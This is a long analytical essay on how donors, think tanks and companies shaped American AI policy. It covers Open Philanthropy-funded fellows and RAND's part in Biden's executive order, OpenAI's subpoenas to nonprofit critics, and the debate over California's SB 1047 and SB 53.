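In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million to fund what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon trains people who know about AI or biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year placements in government or at think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay them while they work for the government, so a senator with no AI expert on staff can get one for free.

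Politico found Horizon fellows working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Schumer prepare AI legislation. Another fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Open Philanthropy advertised that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation".

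All of that is documented, but the claim that the fellows moved senators towards the donors' priorities is an inference, and the offices mostly disputed it. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity, and the Senate Commerce Committee's worked largely on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides supervised his fellow. An answer would have been most useful in Blumenthal's case, but his spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

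Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, steer people to particular offices or screen them for belief in long-term AI risks. The critics had some evidence against him on screening. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy promised to consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed "ideological diversity" in the same document, so this was hardly a test of belief, but the wording later disappeared from Horizon's description of the programme. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and the foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant.

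David Skaggs, a former congressman and former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of an intermediary looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through an arm's-length foundation. Reporting Politico's findings in Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) called the influence "covert". That goes too far, because Horizon listed its fellows and their employers on its website. Still, a lobbyist who met a fellow in a senator's office would have had to look up two organisations to learn who was paying.

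The arrangement had precedents. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for fellows in Congress, as both Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discussed an earlier case in which the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a heavy investor in AI companies, indirectly paid the chief of staff of the White House science office. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, criticized both Schmidt and Open Philanthropy when he told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook".

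### RAND and Biden's executive order

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for research on AI risk and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Also in April, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed members of another donor's network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, explained that the draft was not final.

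In December Bordelon wrote about the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed on 30 October. Section 4 required companies training very large models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. Bordelon's sources for RAND's part in the order were an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*. The conservative site Liberty Nation reprinted the researcher's complaint that, by recommending key provisions, RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation". Hiday answered that RAND exists to research critical topics and share its work, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

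RAND did not deny helping with the order. It later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting it, which can be true if Alstott and others drafted it. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that some RAND employees feared that the organization, after taking the foundation's money, had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy.

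Hiday said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing RAND's conclusions. A simpler reason to doubt that the grants bought those conclusions is that Matheny and Alstott were well-known effective altruists, who would probably have wanted reporting rules for large models whoever was paying. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), though otherwise unfriendly to the network, observed that donors often choose people who already agree with them. The money still matters, because it lets people who share a rich donor's views hire staff and have a draft ready when the White House wants one, which people without such a donor usually can't do.

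Matheny's career is the best evidence that these organisations formed a network. He was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, with $97 million between 2019 and 2021. He then went to the Biden White House and later to RAND. He sat on Horizon's board, and in September 2023 he joined the five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic. While at the White House, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Records that the Washington Examiner obtained show that Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying his wages while he worked at the White House.

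Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the story into a formal inquiry in September 2024. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he demanded a detailed account of RAND's role and noted that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023, the month before Biden signed it. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", since its money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He was also wrong to present Section 4 as a plan to control speech, continuing the administration's dealings with social media companies. The reporting requirement covered training runs and safety tests, which have little to do with online posts.

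### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy and now directed its AI strategy, was married to Daniela Amodei and had once shared a home with her brother Dario. The three men were funding advice on how to regulate AI while Moskovitz owned part of an AI company and Muehlhauser helped govern it.

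Levine said it was "misguided" to think money motivated any of them, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He will not get richer from them, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Some of the people who hope for its grants also advise governments on AI.

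Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on any subject in which their funder has policy interests. That rule would be easy to apply and would not require anyone to guess at motives. It would also have kept most Horizon fellows from working on AI, the subject Congress needed them for.

Whether the conflict did any harm depends partly on whom the proposed rules would have helped. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine disagreed, saying that rules aimed at frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller developers free. Both can be right about different firms. A startup that builds applications on someone else's model gains when only the model's maker needs a licence, but a startup that wants to train its own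 frontier model has to pay for the licence before it has earned anything. A company like Anthropic would have benefited from having fewer competitors of the second kind. But Anthropic did not ask for licensing, and its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, and his company had no such ties to Open Philanthropy by the end of that year.

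### What changed in policy

Congress never enacted licensing, the network's most ambitious request. The network's clearest success was the reporting rules in Biden's order, but they applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

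Limits on selling advanced chips to China mattered more. Buchanan was one of their main designers, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep them. The Washington Examiner presented this as officials linked to a donor pursuing what the donor's company wanted. That is hard to believe because the first major controls came out in October 2022, when Anthropic was less than two years old and had nothing on sale. The controls also had support well beyond effective altruism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that national security hawks also wanted them, as a way to stop China from using AI for its military. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

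Wealthy donors had more influence on AI policy in Washington than most interest groups ever get, but "capture" is the wrong word for it. A captured regulator keeps serving the interest that captured it, even at the public's expense. The donors' allies helped draft one executive order and got some of what they wanted in it, and they helped with a chip policy that other people also wanted. A new president then cancelled the order.

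Venkatasubramanian worried instead that Congress had the patience for only one AI law and would devote it to science fiction. He was right that its patience was limited, but it passed no comprehensive law on either existential risk or bias. Biden's order also had long sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. The charge of donor capture probably did more lasting damage to safety advocates than their opponents' arguments about risk, because it made AI safety look like one side's cause. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI & Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) that money going to the rival camps had left policymakers either leaning into AI safety or, like the Trump administration, pushing back against it.

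### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, extended the charge from policy to public opinion in November 2025, when he argued that Americans distrusted AI because of "propaganda money". He had attacked Anthropic on similar grounds a month before. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt calculated that a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing the risk. She called the result a top-down movement, with Open Philanthropy "by far" its largest funder.

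A billion dollars is plausible as a worldwide total, but it depends heavily on what is included. AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research at $336 million, which is close to Campos and Schiff's count for 2023 and so probably leaves out later grants. Bankman-Fried's fund added about $32 million before it collapsed. For the total to reach a billion with Open Philanthropy still far ahead of other donors, Weiss-Blatt must be using a broader definition than AlgorithmWatch's, perhaps one that includes policy centres like CSET. A single gift can also change the total substantially. The cryptocurrency that Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute in 2021 was worth some $660 million on paper.

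Much of this money went to research, including technical work that the AI companies themselves use. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade elite institutions, and that serious attempts to reach the public through online video were recent. This makes it unlikely that the aim was to frighten ordinary Americans.

Sacks cited a survey by the polling company Ipsos as evidence that the donors' money had swayed public opinion. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI did more good than harm, against 39% in the United States. But the figure was also low in Canada, at 40%, and in the Netherlands, at 36%, and nobody has accused effective altruists of spending heavily to influence the Dutch public. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating,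 bias and losing their jobs, not about what the billionaires feared. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said the foundation valued technological progress and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks.

Critics have since extended the accusation to journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks the Tarbell fellowship, which places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and *The Guardian* and gets a significant part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint. It compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer bad news by calling for more research, and argues that AI companies ward off regulation by filling the debate with possible future risks. If that is right, the warnings work in Sacks's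 favor. Both accounts can be true only if the warnings hurt most of the industry and help one company, which is what the industry's political committees now say about Anthropic.

### The industry's own spending

The grants to Horizon, RAND and CSET mentioned so far, all from one foundation, add up to about $115 million between 2019 and 2023, or roughly $23 million a year. Meta, one of the biggest corporate lobbyists, reported spending a similar amount on federal lobbying in 2023, about $19 million. OpenAI reported only $260,000 that year and about $1.8 million the next. The comparison is rough, since the grants paid for research on many subjects and lobbying reports leave out whatever companies give to think tanks.

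Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 3,400 lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023, most of them for companies and trade associations, compared with Horizon's dozen or so fellows. A fellow who helps write a bill in a senator's office has as much influence as many outside lobbyists, but probably not as much as 200.

For scholars like Raji, who wanted Congress to deal with discrimination and privacy, the relevant comparison was with their own side's resources, not industry's. Their side had a loose alliance of civil rights groups, which held a briefing on Capitol Hill that September attended by one senator. One interviewee in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI policy fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided", which was true among groups that wanted AI regulated. Industry spending caught up quickly once companies felt threatened. By the autumn of 2025, Leading the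 Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), had raised more than $100 million from investors and AI firms to resist regulation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI began using the courts to find out who was paying its critics. Musk was already suing the company over its charitable purpose, and that February he led a $97.4 billion offer to buy it. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) called the bid a sham. Its lawyers then sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed its plan to become a more conventional company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven received them. They included the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, which gives grants across the Bay Area and is not an AI safety group.

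Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", including whether the funders held shares in competitors worth billions. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, which quotes her, also reports that OpenAI saw a possible link to Musk because the chair of one group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple behind the company had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

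Asking about Musk was reasonable in some cases, since he had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute and had signed its pause letter. But the demands went far beyond him. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of a watchdog called The Midas Project, learned on 19 August that a man was at his door with legal papers. The demands covered every source of the group's funding, with dates and amounts, and every document about OpenAI's governance or restructuring. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Johnston told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that if Musk was behind the group, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". The group's files held confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees.

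A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena during dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a three-person group that had helped with SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI safety. The subpoena covered all documents and communications about the law and its "potential impact on OpenAI". This had no obvious connection to Musk's bid. Another group reportedly had to produce its communications about two other California bills.

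Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, so OpenAI was entitled to ask why, and that serving papers through a sheriff was standard procedure. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how it would fit with other standards. thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, answered by pointing to the company's letter to California's governor. He accepted that subpoenas are routine and said he could have understood a narrow request about Musk or Meta. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests might suit a fight between giant companies but were "really oppressive" for small nonprofits. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that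 "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

The court also had doubts. In August the judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's plans said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was trying to obtain with that permission. The main judge in the case let OpenAI's claims against Musk go ahead that month (Malay Mail, 2025). But on 29 August a magistrate judge ruled that further inquiries into the bid, and into any part Meta had played, would have to wait, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

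Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to hand over everything, and he didn't. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston's lasting problem was getting insurance. Every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said, "and that's another way of constraining speech."

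OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. PBS News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* noted that a jury threw out Musk's lawsuit in 2026. The groups continued to deny that Musk had paid them to attack the company. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her organisation had met OpenAI's representatives months before its subpoena arrived and told them it had no ties to Musk.

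## California's SB 1047 in 2024

On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make companies guard against catastrophes caused by their most powerful AI models. Most of the leading AI companies were in California, so a state law could have much of the effect of a national one. The legislature passed the bill in late August, something Congress had not managed to do, as Kohler and Klaus observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

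In California politics, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose it or help write it. SB 1047 had three, all named on the first page of its paperwork, so the role of AI safety advocates was easy to see. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement the year before. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group that later shortened its name to Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

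### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations (the figure in Biden's executive order) and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. In its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

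Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted version. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not punish employees who warned the state about dangers.

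The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. Harm did not count if the model had only repeated information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

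The state's attorney general could sue companies that broke these rules. If a violation had caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be about $10 million. A court could also award damages or order a company to stop the violation.

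### How it changed between February and August

Wiener's original bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), had no cost threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and any model likely to perform about as well. By April an amendment had set the standard for comparison as what a model of that size could do in 2024. Because developers get better results from the same computing every year, a modest company might have matched those 2024 models within a few years for much less money, and the law would have covered it. Startups therefore had good reason to worry that spring. By June Wiener had added the $100 million threshold, which removed most of that reason.

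The early text was also stricter about what developers had to promise. They could avoid most of the duties only by being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. Otherwise they had to implement all relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The final text required them only to "consider" such guidance and to take "reasonable care", a standard with centuries of precedent. The new office became a nine-member board with a narrower job.

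Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged the most significant of the August amendments to be a limit on the attorney general's power to penalise companies for negligent safety practices. The earlier version would have allowed penalties before those practices hurt anyone. Anthropic asked Wiener to limit penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent, and he agreed, which considerably weakened the bill's power to prevent harm. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the weakened version 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9.

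### Objections to the text

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from the day Wiener introduced it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Startups and their investors joined them only in late spring. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) launched a website with a form letter for voters, where it claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". In August, a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent Wiener a 14-page letter disputing his account of the bill, according to Pirate Wires (2024).

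The most serious objection concerned open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the modern AI boom, wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would kill open models, because developers can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Yann LeCun of Meta also thought the bill would end open-source AI. By the time Li wrote, Wiener had limited the requirement to copies "controlled by a developer", but Brookings found that another clause still referred to covered models without that limit. The final amendments fixed that clause.

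A company that publishes a model's weights knows that users can remove its safeguards. Brookings estimated that this took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the open models of the day. If someone then used the model in an attack, a jury might decide that the company had not taken reasonable care when it published the weights. Under the bill, the original developer also remained responsible for cheap modifications by other people. Most startups would never have trained a covered model, but many build on models that Meta gives away, and they would have suffered if Meta had stopped. Both sides were right that the bill would discourage companies from publishing weights, but they disagreed about whether that was bad. Supporters could fairly argue that a company should hesitate before publishing a model that might help kill thousands of people.

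In a letter quoted by Geek News Central (2024), the startup investor Y Combinator objected to holding developers liable for misuse. It argued that responsibility should rest with the people who abuse a model, because its developers cannot foresee every application. The bill required developers to take reasonable care against a short list of disasters, not to foresee every application, and Brookings pointed out that ordinary negligence law already expects this care of AI companies. a16z claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost. Brookings called this a misreading, though the June version did set no minimum dollar amount for fine-tuning, only a threshold of 3 × 10^25 calculations, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars to reach.

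Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor who once led Google's deep learning research, thought legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography, and leave the underlying models alone. This works well when a court can find the user and repair the damage, but badly for a biological weapon, because the user may be dead or abroad and the law can be enforced only after people have been harmed.

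OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules. Several of California's Democrats in Congress agreed. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Wiener that the bill put hypothetical dangers ahead of existing harms such as discrimination. She then joined Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and five other members in asking Newsom for a veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "ill informed". Wiener told Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), published on the campaign site Safe Secure AI, that some of her claims were inaccurate and that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

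Critics claimed that the bill would require developers to follow NIST guidance that did not exist yet. Supporters replied in Safe Secure AI's *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill had no such requirement and that NIST had published relevant guidance in July. The final text did not include the requirement, but the February version did.

Opponents also cited one another. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely, a supporter of the bill, traced how Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same members. By late August Newsom was hearing from many critics who seemed independent, but some of them were relying on the same reading of the bill's text.

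### Charges about the backers

LeCun blamed the bill on "existential risk" think tanks, which he called delusional. Ng had been saying since 2023 that some large companies stoked fear of extinction to get rules that would hold back open-source competitors. Critics also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety testing and might have gained customers from the bill. Hendrycks said in July that he would give up his stake, and invited investors who opposed the bill to do the same. Li, OpenAI and the members of Congress mostly limited their criticism to the bill and its effects.

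The charge that doomers and effective altruists were behind the bill was partly true. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars, and the Assembly committee's analysis twice mentioned the possibility of human extinction. But by September the supporters also included the *Los Angeles Times* editorial board, the Service Employees International Union in California, the actors' union and more than 110 current and former employees of the top five AI companies. People could also support the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction, since its definition of critical harm started at $500 million of damage.

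Regulatory capture fits the facts much less well. Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought the bill. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, after getting his amendments, wrote only that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. If large companies had wanted SB 1047 as a barrier against smaller ones, their trade groups would hardly have opposed it months before the startups noticed it. One could still object that the bill's text might have helped large companies unintentionally by discouraging open models.

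Supporters, too, questioned their opponents' motives. In *Californians Want Controls on AI* (2024), Lovely noted that a16z had invested in Li's billion-dollar startup and that she had not disclosed this in her article. He added that Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options of four large technology companies, and that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million from the industry over their careers. Li's readers should have been told about the investment, but the shutdown clause was badly drafted regardless of who funded her startup.

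Wiener compared the fight to the one between the street gangs in *West Side Story*. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he told Fortune (2024).

### The claim that developers could go to jail

In June, Y Combinator circulated a letter from startup founders who warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The warning seems to have come from the bill's perjury provision. The February version required developers who judged a model safe enough to skip most of the bill's duties to certify their reasons to the state "under penalty of perjury". According to its official summary, the bill expanded the crime of perjury, a felony in California that carries up to four years in prison.

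The California Legislature's text of 8 April shows that Wiener had added protection for a developer who made a "good faith error" about a model's safety, as long as the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it complied. The Legislature's next version, eight days later, extended the perjury clause to the annual certificate, which the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory shows that the clause was still there in the summer, but Wiener dropped it in the August amendments. The final text still required an executive to sign a statement of compliance, but lying in it would have brought only civil penalties.

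Perjury means stating something as true while knowing it is false. An executive who hid a dangerous test result from the state could therefore have gone to prison under any version of the bill before August, but no version allowed prison for an engineer who failed to foresee a misuse. Wiener called the founders' claim "categorically false", and his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) explained that honest mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury. Brookings agreed but reported a more reasonable worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

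The false claim still helped change the bill. Wiener lost little by dropping the perjury clause, since prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury, and he may have thought the clause was not worth another month of argument.

### Polls that gave opposite answers

Both sides claimed that the public was with them. In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, asked Californians about a law that would require safety tests and create liability for catastrophic harm. The question, in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), included arguments for and against. In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, used a different pollster for its own survey, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). In September AIPI wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and published the answers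 in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll | Part of the description | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | "conduct safety tests and create liability for AI model developers" | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | "small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance" | 62% | 25% |

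The Chamber's question included no argument for the bill. It mentioned "state bureaucrats" and the danger that companies would leave California, and it came right after a question telling respondents that AI could bring the state up to 11 million jobs. Its description was also misleading, because by August the bill applied only to companies spending very large sums on a single model, and few people would call such a company a small startup. Fines of the size it described were possible, however, since a repeat violation could have cost about $30 million even for a model that barely passed the $100 million threshold.

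Supporters also wrote one-sided questions. In September, Economic Security California Action polled 1,136 voters nationwide with a question that presented only the case for the bill, and 78% supported it.

Support in the Chamber's poll was 34 points lower than in the September poll with Ball. Each survey had about 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of three or four points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. Wording probably explains most of it, but the pollsters also used different answer options, and Wiener amended the bill between the two surveys. Such a large gap suggests that many people had no firm opinion of SB 1047 and formed one from the description they were given. The September poll deserves the most weight because an opponent of the bill helped write it. It found majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

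The same poll also gave respondents lists of the bill's prominent supporters and opponents, along with each side's arguments. After reading them, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. The supporters' lead had fallen from 37 points to 15. Because the arguments changed along with the names, the poll cannot show how much of the drop was due to who was speaking.

### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

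Newsom's point about uses was the same as Ng's, and he shared the industry's fear of "curtailing the very innovation" that made California rich. But most opponents had complained that the bill covered too many developers, while Newsom complained that it covered too few models. Wiener noticed that the governor was faulting the bill for going both too far and not far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom was right that the bill left a gap, because the state could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor. Wiener had added that floor to reassure startups, and Newsom used it as part of his case for the veto.

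Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He rejected two views common among the bill's opponents, that there was "no problem here to solve" and that California should leave the subject to Washington. He did not mention prison, perjury, China, doomers, effective altruists or companies seeking an advantage. He also did not mention open models, though he had said earlier that month that he worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers.

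Lovely blamed lobbying. He wrote that a16z had hired lobbyists close to Newsom, and thought Pelosi's statement was probably the "death knell". This explanation is a guess about Newsom's motives, but it is plausible, since a governor with national ambitions had little to gain from defying both Pelosi and the state's richest industry.

### SB 53, a year later

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Li, would propose "workable guardrails". Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from AI companies, and Wiener amended his new bill, SB 53, to follow it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It was the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and New York followed in December with its RAISE Act.

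SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. It dropped SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It also did not create a new duty of care that would let the state sue over a disaster. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so critics could not plausibly call the law a threat to small startups. The leading laboratories had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the law largely required them to keep their existing commitments.

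Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill. OpenAI told Newsom that laboratories should have to comply only with federal standards, and a16z suggested that some state AI bills might violate the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Neither company campaigned as it had in 2024. Their remaining argument was about which government should make the rules, and it soon became a fight over federal preemption, in which Congress or the White House would override state laws.

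Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 gives a rough test of how much the accusations about supporters' motives mattered. Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, so anyone who distrusted SB 1047 because of its backers had nearly the same reasons to distrust SB 53. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so it leaves out smaller models, the gap Newsom had complained about in 2024. The biggest change was a lighter burden on companies. This suggests that the burden on industry mattered more in 2024 than Newsom admitted in his message, and that suspicion of doomers and effective altruists mattered little to his decision.

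The comparison with SB 53 is imperfect because Newsom's own experts had prepared the way for that bill and he could present it as his idea. The accusations about motives may also have had an effect before SB 1047 reached him. They gave founders whom the bill would never have covered a reason to see it as an attack on them, and the founders' letters gave politicians a more sympathetic group to defend than Google or Meta. But after months of these accusations, both houses still passed SB 1047 by about three to one.

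## The White House dispute with Anthropic in 2025

On 11 February 2025, JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told world leaders at a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Britain had chosen "AI safety" as the title of the first summit in the series, in 2023. Critics of AI safety advocates had been making similar arguments online for two years. Over the ten months after the speech, the Trump administration began to act on these arguments, mainly targeting Anthropic, the AI company closest to the advocates.

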